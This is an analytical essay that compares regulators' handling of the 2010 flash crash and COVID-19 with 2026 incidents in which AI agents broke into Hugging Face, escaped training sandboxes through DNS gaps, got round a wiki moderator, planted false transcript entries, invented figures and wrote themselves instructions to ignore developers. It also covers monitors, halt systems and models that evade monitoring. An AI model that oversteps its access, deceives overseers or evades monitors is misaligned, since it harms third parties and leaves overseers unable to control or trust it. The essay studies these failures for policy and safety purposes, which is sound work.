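Knight's failure shows the limits of a rule that relies on each firm to build its own controls. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that the rule already covered duplicate orders and required limits on a firm's total exposure. The SEC did not discover that Knight's controls were inadequate until they had failed. It then fined the company $12 million, less than 3% of what the accident had already cost it. The risk of such losses gave other brokers a strong reason to check their software, whatever the SEC did.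 AI developers have less reason to check theirs, because much of the direct harm can fall on another company, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The price bands' most severe test came on 24 August 2015, when markets opened sharply lower after a fall in China. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of about three each. Most of these products are funds that trade like shares and hold a basket of other shares. Another safeguard seems to have set off the halts in these funds. Measures meant to prevent a crash delayed the start of NYSE trading in nearly half of the shares the funds held. Traders then could not tell what the funds were worth, the funds' prices plunged, and the bands halted trading in them.

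This explanation is incomplete, because the price of a large fund of Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, even though those shares had opened on time. But the day shows that a defence can cause harm by responding too readily, as when prey hide so long that they go hungry. China fared worse in January 2016, when its new market-wide halt closed the share market early on two of the halt's first four trading days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. The authorities then suspended the halt mechanism.

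The American market-wide halts did better in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic caused panic selling. Since 2013 they had been set to trigger at falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500. They stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days that month, and each time it resumed without a wave of penny trades. The fall of 6 May 2010 would also have crossed the new 7% threshold. But March 2020 was more like 1987 than 2010, because investors had an obvious reason to sell and prices fell over days, so it was an easy test of whether regulators had learned about fast programs.

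### Whether the lesson carries over to AI agents

Regulators' response to the flash crash gives some support to people who trust in foresight. Regulators introduced a reasonable defence within five weeks, corrected its faults over the following years, and applied it to trading programs without being able to understand each one. If other institutions adapted to rogue agents as quickly, they would not stay naive for long.

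But regulators had advantages in financial markets that they would lack on the open internet. All E-mini trades take place on one exchange, so the CME could stop them with a single command. Shares trade on several exchanges, so pausing trading on one was of limited use until the pause applied to all. The internet is more like the stock market, but with far more places for activity to move to and no authority that can order them all to stop. The nearest equivalent is the emergency stops that AI companies have built for their own models, but these cannot stop a model running on someone else's computers.

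Brokers also need a licence and are responsible for their customers' orders, so regulators could find Knight's owners the same morning. The exchanges could cancel the worst trades, whereas Hugging Face could not undo the theft of data. Perhaps most important, the five-second pause worked because other traders wanted to buy once they had time to think. A pause during a break-in would not bring in anyone to help, and a hostile agent could use the time to copy itself.

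The comparison is closer for particular services. A package library, a cloud company or a payment network knows its customers to some degree and can suspend all of them at once. Each could copy the price bands by limiting how far an account may depart from its recent activity within a few minutes, whether a person or an AI agent controls it. The events of August 2015 are a reason to test how such limits interact before many services adopt them, because one service's software may classify another's pause as an attack.

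### What regulators expect from AI trading agents

Financial regulators have begun to consider programs that learn their own strategies. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and all sell at once in a crisis. It also said that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without its human managers intending or noticing this. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, told them in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended, and make decisions that are hard to trace.

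Existing safeguards partly cover AI agents. Price bands and halts apply to any trade, and the market access rule makes a broker responsible for an AI agent's orders just as for a person's. The law against spoofing is less suitable because it requires an intention to cancel the order. Prosecutors could show Sarao's intention partly because he had asked programmers for software that would cancel his orders. If an agent learns by trial and error that cancelled orders are profitable, there may be no such request. An agent with its own wallet can also trade on some cryptocurrency exchanges that have no brokers and no trading halt shared across exchanges.

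Data could again be the slowest part to fix. If agents at forty firms sold at the same moment because they ran on the same model, the American audit trail would help investigators find the firms, but it was not designed to record which model each one used. Since 2018, European rules have also required firms to report which person or algorithm made each investment decision. But an algorithm's identifier is specific to the firm, so regulators would still need to add the underlying model to these reports to see what the forty firms had in common.

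## How institutions met COVID-19 in early 2020

The flash crash surprised most regulators, but governments had spent years preparing for a pandemic. Scientists had forecast one, officials had rehearsed their response, and researchers had ranked countries by how well they were expected to cope. COVID-19 is therefore a better test of whether foresight protects institutions from naivety. The disease caused about 22 million excess deaths worldwide, according to *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's official inquiry into the pandemic.

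### Rehearsals and rankings

In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a British rehearsal set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. Its report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which travellers brought a new influenza virus home from China and 586,000 Americans died. Officials taking part were often unsure which agency was in charge.

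Event 201 was the exercise that most resembled the COVID-19 pandemic. Johns Hopkins University and its partners held it in New York on 18 October 2019, about two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed an unusual pneumonia. The fictional virus was a coronavirus similar to the one that caused SARS, which killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003, but people with mild symptoms could easily spread the fictional virus.

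That same month, Johns Hopkins and two other organisations published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Both later recorded far more COVID-19 deaths per person than many countries ranked below them.

Researchers disagree about how badly the index failed. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022 and found that preparedness scores had no meaningful relationship with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths, adjusted for age, and found that countries with higher scores did somewhat better, although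 the United States still did much worse than its score implied. One of these researchers had helped to create the index, but the adjustments are reasonable because poor countries tend to have younger populations and to leave more deaths uncounted. The index probably measured useful resources but not whether a government would use them in time.

Britain made little use of the lessons of its rehearsals. A committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017, after Cygnus, and never met again. The board it set up to fix the problems did not meet for a year after November 2018. Matt Hancock, then the health secretary, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

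An earlier exercise, Alice, had simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadlier coronavirus that spreads to people from camels. It produced 12 actions, but Britain's health department never made anyone responsible for carrying them out. Officials did not complete a briefing on how South Korea had handled MERS or a plan comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation. The association that represents local councils did not learn of Alice until 2022.

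### Slow recognition in Wuhan and abroad

The virus could have emerged between mid-October and mid-December 2019, according to the opening statement at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), and the first reported case dates from 12 December. Health officials in Wuhan alerted local hospitals to a cluster of pneumonia cases on 30 December. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned his colleagues. On 20 January the Chinese authorities publicly confirmed that the disease was spreading from person to person.

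The recognition lag was 21 days, counting from the alert to hospitals. Counting from the first reported case gives 39 days, but this is less fair because one case of pneumonia in winter is little evidence of a new disease. The delay was a level 1 failure, because officials had noticed an unfamiliar illness but had not publicly classified it as one that people could catch from each other.

Other countries had less excuse, since they could watch Wuhan go into lockdown on 23 January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the World Health Organization (WHO) convened, reported in 2021 that the WHO could have declared an international emergency on 22 January instead of 30 January. But the panel found that most countries did little after the declaration and waited to see what would happen.

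In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on the inquiry's second report, Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month" for Britain. Ministers knew that in a reasonable worst case the virus might infect up to 80% of the population. Yet The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* notes that until late February, ministers in Scotland and Northern Ireland discussed it only under "any other business". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) blames the lost month partly on misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared. Past preparation had made ministers less alert.

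### Plans for a different disease

Britain had planned for an influenza pandemic and for small outbreaks of very dangerous diseases, but "Covid-19 was neither," as Hallett (2025) writes in the second report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*.

The difference matters because each kind of disease needs a different defence. Someone with influenza typically infects the next person within two or three days, often without symptoms, so health workers cannot trace contacts fast enough to help much. British planners concentrated on coping with an influenza pandemic rather than stopping it. For diseases like SARS, they did plan to trace contacts and isolate patients, but only on a tiny scale. England's four new treatment centres for dangerous airborne diseases had eight beds in total.

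SARS was easier to stop because few people spread it before they felt ill. Evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) explains that isolating people with symptoms was therefore enough to end the outbreak. Singanayagam and Zambon (2020), in *Are asymptomatic people with COVID-19 infectious?*, a paper for Public Health England, point out that such measures depend on how much transmission happens without symptoms. A simple version of the calculation is

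R = R₀ × s,

where R₀ is the number of people each patient would infect if nobody intervened, s is the share of those infections that happen before or without symptoms, and R is the number left if everyone isolates as soon as they feel ill. The outbreak shrinks only if R is below 1.

Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others (an R₀ of 3), but everyone with symptoms stays at home. If 10% of transmission comes from people without symptoms, each case leads to an average of 0.3 new ones and the outbreak soon dies out. If 40% does, each case leads to 1.2 new ones and the outbreak keeps growing. Health workers then have to find infected people who feel well. This requires mass testing and contact tracing, and no British exercise had rehearsed either.

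British advisers heard early that the virus might spread without symptoms. The Herald reports that on 28 January the government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, noted "limited evidence" of this. The same day, England's chief medical officer told Hancock of "credible evidence" from Germany. Singanayagam and Zambon were still weighing the evidence on 2 April, in the ninth version of their paper. Waiting for better evidence is normal in science, but here it meant relying on a defence that might already have failed.

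Institutions also misjudged how the virus spread. On 28 March 2020 the WHO told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. Britain's first big campaign, on 4 March, was about washing hands. Its health department did not release a film on ventilation until 18 November, and "Fresh Air" joined the official slogan in March 2021. Washing hands does little about a virus that hangs in the air indoors, so this was level 2 naivety, though only a partial case because keeping people apart also reduces airborne spread. Institutions could have recognised the risk earlier, since Japan was already telling people in March 2020 to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact.

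### What a week's delay costs

Some measures were the right kind but came too late, a level 3 failure. If cases double every d days, waiting t days multiplies them by 2^(t/d). If they double every three days, waiting a week multiplies them by 2^(7/3), or about five. A thousand cases become about 5,000 after one week and about 25,000 after two.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which British advisers at first overestimated. On 16 March SAGE thought that cases might be doubling every five to six days. A week later it estimated that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three to four days. At the midpoints of these ranges, a week's delay multiplies cases by about 2.4 under the first estimate and by four under the second, so a minister who relied on the first would have badly underestimated the effect of waiting.

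The UK government advised people to limit their contacts on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. Hallett cites modelling which suggests that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The simple calculation with a three-day doubling time predicts a reduction of about 80%. A 48% reduction corresponds to deaths doubling every 7.4 days. The modelled reduction is most likely smaller because people had already started to stay at home after the advice of 16 March, which slowed the spread of the virus in the week before the lockdown.

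The figure of 23,000 covers only the first wave. BBC's *Lockdown could have been avoided* notes that the inquiry does not say an earlier lockdown would have reduced the pandemic's total UK death toll, which was 227,000 by 2023. Some critics reject the inquiry's conclusion altogether. A commentator for UnHerd (2025) accuses the inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths.

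That dispute is about lockdowns, and the case for acting early doesn't depend on them. Hallett thinks that milder restrictions, imposed sooner, might have shortened the lockdown or even made it unnecessary. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser at the time, told the inquiry that his main lesson was to impose restrictions "earlier than you would like".

### Whether inexperience was the cause

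The British government acted too late again in autumn 2020, although its defences should have improved with experience if naivety had been the problem. By September it had more tests, better data and six months' knowledge of the virus, and scientists had been predicting a second wave since early in the pandemic. England went into another lockdown on 5 November. Hallett calls the repetition "inexcusable". Governments repeated the mistake in December, when they pressed on with plans to relax the rules for Christmas while a more contagious variant spread.

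The four governments did learn some lessons. Scotland responded quickly to local outbreaks and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn, and all four planned their way out of the 2021 lockdown more carefully. But inexperience cannot explain most of the delay in the second wave. More likely, ministers delayed because they disliked imposing costly restrictions while case numbers were still low.

Cygnus had shown that Britain was also unprepared for severe influenza, the pandemic it had studied most, so its weakness against COVID-19 partly reflected a general lack of preparedness. The mistakes planners made because they had influenza in mind, such as preparing so little for contact tracing, are stronger evidence of naivety.

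### Countries that had met SARS or MERS

Taiwan and South Korea are the usual examples of countries that did well because they had experience. The table compares them with five others, using official death counts.

| Country | Rank in the 2019 index | Earlier coronavirus outbreak | COVID-19 deaths per million by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Not ranked | SARS, 346 cases | 0.3 |
| New Zealand | 35 | SARS, 1 case | 5 |
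| South Korea | 9 | MERS, 186 cases | 18 |
| Australia | 4 | SARS, 6 cases | 35 |
| Canada | 5 | SARS, 251 cases | 410 |
| United States | 1 | SARS, 27 cases | 1,050 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | SARS, 4 cases | 1,100 |

The best argument that experience helped is that South Korea and Taiwan both used defences they had built after earlier outbreaks. South Korea added isolation beds and organised a network of public and private laboratories after MERS arrived in 2015. In December 2019 its disease control agency rehearsed a scenario in which a family had caught a mysterious pneumonia in China, and worked out how to test for an unknown coronavirus. On 27 January, with four confirmed cases, officials asked companies to produce a test, and they approved the first one a week later. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December. It restricted travel early, quickly traced people who might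 have caught the virus and put them in quarantine.

But New Zealand and Australia also did well, with almost no experience of either disease. Both are islands that closed their borders early. Taiwan is an island too, and South Korea's only land border is closed. Canada had one of the worst SARS outbreaks outside Asia, and its COVID-19 death rate was well under half that of the United States but still more than 20 times South Korea's. China set up a national reporting system after SARS, but it didn't prevent the delay in Wuhan.

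Seven countries are too few to separate the effect of experience of earlier epidemics from those of geography, public trust and luck. Experience was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient, but it probably helped, since it explains why Taiwan and South Korea had the right tools ready. Even so, Hong Kong, which had suffered badly from SARS, controlled COVID-19 for only two years. The Omicron variant spread widely there in early 2022, when many of the oldest residents were still unvaccinated, and for a time Hong Kong's death rate was among the highest in the world.

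Experience can also mislead. Swine flu was so mild in 2009 that, in Hallett's view, it gave British governments a false sense of security. Participants in Cygnus relied on their memories of the 2009 pandemic instead of consulting the plans.

Britain could have learned from Asia's experience without having an outbreak of its own. People can pass on such lessons in writing, as Hugging Face did after its break-in, but the lessons help only if others read them. In September 2020 the British health department acknowledged that it might have built up testing sooner if it had better understood Asian countries' responses.

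### A vaccine in eleven months

Scientists adapted much faster than governments. Chinese researchers published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Moderna settled on a vaccine design two days later, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Britain began vaccinating the public on 8 December, 332 days after the genome was published. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps.

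This speed depended on earlier work. Researchers studying MERS had found how to hold the spike protein, which coronaviruses use to enter cells, in the shape that best trains the immune system. Others had spent decades learning to deliver genetic instructions to cells as messenger RNA. Scientists at Oxford had tested a MERS vaccine in people and could reuse its design. These researchers did not need to predict the new virus because they had worked on a related one and on general methods.

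The vaccine still came too late for the first wave and most of the second. Until it arrived, governments depended on slower, cruder measures that they knew less about. Between 2009 and January 2020, Britain had spent only about £3.8 million on "hibernated" studies, which researchers design in advance and start when an outbreak begins.

### How far the case carries over to AI agents

In May 2020, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna compared the pandemic to a gradual arrival of advanced AI in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. Some people expect a gradual arrival to be safer because institutions would have time to notice warning signs, learn from experience and agree that there is a serious problem. Krakovna argued that institutions had all these advantages in the pandemic and that most of them wasted them. Her argument is persuasive about human behavior,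 because ministers who leave a committee idle for three years, or feel reassured because a board exists, could do the same with a plan for rogue agents.

The comparison is weaker where it depends on how the threat behaves. A virus can mutate into a form that spreads faster, as it did in late 2020, but it cannot plan or find out what a health department intends to do next. The agents on DseWiki worked out the moderator's method and got around it. A measure that works against a virus in one city will probably work in the next, but agents may learn to avoid a measure after encountering it once.

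The calculation of delay also applies only partly to AI agents. Infections kept doubling because each patient infected others, which took almost no resources, whereas each copy of an agent costs money to run. If the number of agents stays constant, a week's delay adds a week's harm, which may be serious, but it does not multiply the harm by five. The calculation would apply to self-sovereign agents that earned or stole enough to keep multiplying, until they ran short of money or computing power.

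Transmission without symptoms has a closer parallel in AI agents. Isolating sick people fails when people pass on most infections before they feel ill. Similarly, cancelling an agent's access after it misbehaves fails if it does most of its damage while it still looks like an ordinary customer. In both cases, defenders have to look for the threat before there are symptoms or obvious misbehavior.

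That is harder with agents because they are harder to count. Once laboratories had a test, they could swab a random sample of households and estimate how many people were infected, as Britain's national statistics office did from 2020. No test reliably distinguishes a rogue agent from a lawful one, and nobody can take a random sample of the world's computers.

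## How companies and governments responded after July 2026

When OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, California, New York and Illinois already had laws (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315) requiring developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents". But the lawmakers, like Britain's pandemic planners, had prepared for a somewhat different threat.

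### A reporting rule that may not have applied

Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI may have had no duty to report the break-in under any of the three laws. All three laws define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in injured nobody, and the known financial loss was small.

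That leaves a category for models that deceive their developers. An incident belongs in it only if it meets every condition in the table.

| Condition | Why the break-in may meet it | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers | They may just have used every means available, without hiding it |
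| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour | OpenAI was testing attacks on assigned targets, not on real companies | It happened during a hacking test with the safety filters off |
| It showed "materially increased catastrophic risk" | The agents attacked a real company without human direction | The harm was a long way from mass injury or destruction |

Arnold and Llerena think the condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Better hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in its abilities, and the law presumably doesn't treat every improvement as an incident.

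They wrote in July, when little was known about what the agents had done. The evidence that the agents were deceptive is stronger now, because outside investigators later found that agents had planted false entries in transcripts. But it took three experts and their AI assistants to find those entries. A developer can't tell whether these laws apply until it has a good understanding of the incident, and Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce that understanding. Even a compulsory report would have contained little more than a date and a short summary, and OpenAI published both anyway.

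The lawmakers foresaw that a model might escape its developer's control, so they were not naive in the simplest sense, but they described the danger too narrowly. They pictured a model scheming against its makers, as in films, rather than agents attacking another company to do well in a test. The result could still be a level 1 failure, much like that of the stock market halt, whose definition of an emergency did not cover the 2010 crash.

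Arnold and Llerena would require a report whenever an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Deception or loss of control would be enough to trigger a report, but neither would be necessary. They also want the laws to cover unreleased models more fully and to let an agency update the list of reportable events. This would produce many more reports, so they suggest that companies send the less urgent ones in periodic batches. The agency would also need to pass the reports on. Some state laws restrict the sharing of what companies disclose about their internal use of AI, so an office in Illinois could receive a warning and be unable to share it.

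### OpenAI's reforms in August

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then decided case by case which work could resume. By 18 August it had also paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

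Some of the changes fixed weaknesses the agents had used. In July the agents had reached the internet through a single shared package server. OpenAI redesigned the network so that compromising one service would no longer be enough. Its technical report also included a plan to centralise incident response, which makes sense because the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July had not known about the agents' message board.

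OpenAI's new monitoring system is a more general defence. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its visible reasoning and the order of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding something. If an alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

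The last rule may matter most because it would make uncertainty a reason to stop. On 27 June, the on-call staff had let a suspicious test continue. However, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

### A second escape in September

An incident on 20 September tested the reforms. An agent in training was supposed to answer research questions using a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of domain name lookups and used the gap to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. In May, no one at OpenAI had noticed the agents' improvised message board until about two weeks after the first message was posted.

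OpenAI detected the problem better than it responded to it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. That was about two hours too long by the standard OpenAI had set in August. It was a level 3 failure, although it seems to have done little harm.

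OpenAI had already fixed a similar problem in February, with domain name lookups in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. Somebody at the company therefore knew about the weakness, but the training environment still had a version of it seven months later.

*OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is an evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. That assumption failed, but the safety case also assumed that monitoring, an independent defence, would detect any attempt that succeeded, and it did.

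OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, a suspension of 11 days according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). In July the company had stopped its tests for only two days. This time it also decided not to resume the affected training run. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today, that run already penalised escapes of this kind, so OpenAI planned a new one with further measures to keep the model on task.

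On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework for them.

The halt system that OpenAI described on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* is already in use. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes it in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A central "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if researchers forgot to build a stop function into their own programs. If the Control Room breaks down, the frontier models stop.

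The Control Room fixes the fault that let the September run continue. It would not have helped on 27 June, when staff could have stopped the test but chose not to.

### What OpenAI told outsiders

OpenAI has been slower to inform the public than to change its own systems. Within days of the disclosure, it promised a technical report but, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted, gave no date. The report appeared on 26 August, which is reasonable for an investigation of that size.

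OpenAI's handling of the wiki incident is harder to excuse. It acknowledged the incident only after outside researchers had made it public, although its officials had known for weeks, according to Reuters. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI said it was important to be transparent about its changing approach, but it did not mention the wiki. TechSpot reports that an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

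On 16 September OpenAI published accounts of six more incidents and a procedure for disclosing future ones. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the earliest had happened about 11 months before, in October 2025. In one case, a model searched public code for other people's access keys and invented earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones. In another, a model kept summaries for its own later use and added instructions to ignore its developers.

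Under the new procedure, any employee can flag an incident. OpenAI will publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which generally include those involving third parties, go on a slower track. This is reasonable because a victim may need time to repair its systems before attackers learn about the weakness. But the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal would probably fall on the slower track, and the people affected by such incidents have the greatest need to hear quickly. Fried and Sabin note that OpenAI may issue an initial notice before an investigation is complete. A firm deadline for that notice would address most of the problem.

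Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, stressed to Fried and Sabin that the procedure is voluntary. OpenAI could drop it without breaking any law.

### Anthropic's quick review and METR's doubts

Anthropic responded to OpenAI's loss faster than any government did, starting its review two days after the disclosure. Beijing Business Today reports that Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze the configuration of some training environments and paused non-essential training.

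In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR examined this claim in "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report", published on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR also saw examples withheld from the public version, which made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

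If METR is right, the risk could rise with each new model even if Anthropic's safeguards stay as good as they were in July. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect such an increase.

### What governments did and what they proposed

Most government measures either have legal force but began before the break-in, or respond to it but are not yet binding.

| Measure | Date | Legal force | Does it cover tests like those in July? |
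|---|---|---|---|
| American government access to models before release | June 2026 | Voluntary | Not clearly, since it concerns models nearing release |
| American export controls on two Anthropic models | 12 June to 1 July | Binding while they lasted | Officials used them on models already in service |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July | None unless Congress passes it | Only in part |
| European enforcement powers over AI models | 2 August | Binding, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales | Lawyers disagree |
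| European requests for information | October | Official inquiry, but not a formal investigation | Yes |
| Britain's "Manchester Compact" | Proposed 30 November | None | It would cover disclosure of incidents |

The American government acted fastest before the break-in. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

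These events show that a government can act within days when it already has suitable powers. But a check before release would not have prevented the July break-in, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. They want developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from such a model. A company that defied an emergency order from the Department of Homeland Security could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

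Accounts differ on when the government could give such an order. Tom's Hardware describes a power that applies when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. On that reading, it would not have covered the July agents, because their main model was not deployed and the harm was not catastrophic. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) refers to systems that "can cause" such harm, which could cover a dangerous model before it has hurt anyone.

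OpenAI could already switch off its agents in July. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises a different problem, that a capable model might resist a shutdown by copying itself elsewhere, hiding its motives or disabling the switch. The bill's lesser-known provisions fit the July incident better. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that companies would have to report incidents and preserve the records needed to investigate them. Moran had introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, before the break-in, so at least one member of Congress had already seen the need for reporting. On 6 August Lieu said that Congress needed to pass the kill switch bill this year.

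The European Commission's timing was better, partly by luck, because its powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August, a date set long before. On 14 October, 85 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the commissioner Henna Virkkunen announced that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying Euronews, reports that the office had found the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient. By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin that month or slip to January.

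Those investigations may depend on whether the Act applies at all. It exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. There is a similar dispute over the American states' reporting laws. In both cases lawmakers focused on products already released to the public, but the agents did their damage before release.

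Britain's response is the least developed. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, "We need to draw a line in the sand", says that Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a compact on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, which could be useful, but a committee may not be enough, since the ministers who prepared for a pandemic also had one.

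### Whether the agents are changing faster

OpenAI concluded on 7 August, 17 days after it disclosed the break-in, that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety framework. It was still moving its research onto more secure systems at the time. The Commission took five times as long to announce that it had sent questions about the events of July.

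This comparison is a little unfair to regulators. A fine for careless containment applies whichever model escapes, so the law need not change with every release. Updating quickly matters more for defences that depend on how a particular generation of agents behaves.

Monitoring is the best example. The agents in July often spelled out their plans in their visible reasoning, which is largely why OpenAI's new system detected the attack when the company tested it on the old records. The AI Security Institute reported in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. Recent models evaded the monitor more often than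 earlier ones had. The institute concluded that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

OpenAI's system inspects a model's internal activity and actions as well as its reasoning. But the institute's findings suggest that the 15-minute detection in September may not be typical of later models. OpenAI seems to accept that the problem is serious. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes its proposal for shared limits among AI companies, in which the first safety check would be a test of how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the threshold or how a company would pass.

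A company that slows down alone to meet such a standard may lose ground to its rivals, while companies that agree to slow down together may face antitrust lawsuits. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman's support for a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow development helped trigger one. Without a law or an agreement that permits companies to slow down together, the pauses of 2026 may be hard to repeat when pausing becomes more expensive.

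### Preparing for the next incident

OpenAI's repairs to its package server and its domain name filtering mostly address incidents that have already happened. The agent that escaped in September did not need the package server. Multiple network barriers, monitoring and a central halt system are more likely to help next time because they don't depend on guessing which gap an agent will find.

These safeguards all work best in research, where OpenAI can cut its models off from the internet. When employees start using a new model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI considers this a large change in risk, and it then relies more on the model to behave well. A model that has become harder to monitor will therefore gain access to more systems just as it stops being isolated from the internet, which is the strongest barrier.

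The reforms also do nothing about agents that run on other people's computers. The closest thing to a response is still only a proposal. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, urges governments to require companies that host and run models to secure the systems they control. Such a rule would help against a criminal who rents computing power to run an open-weight model, and perhaps against a self-sovereign agent that has to rent its own.

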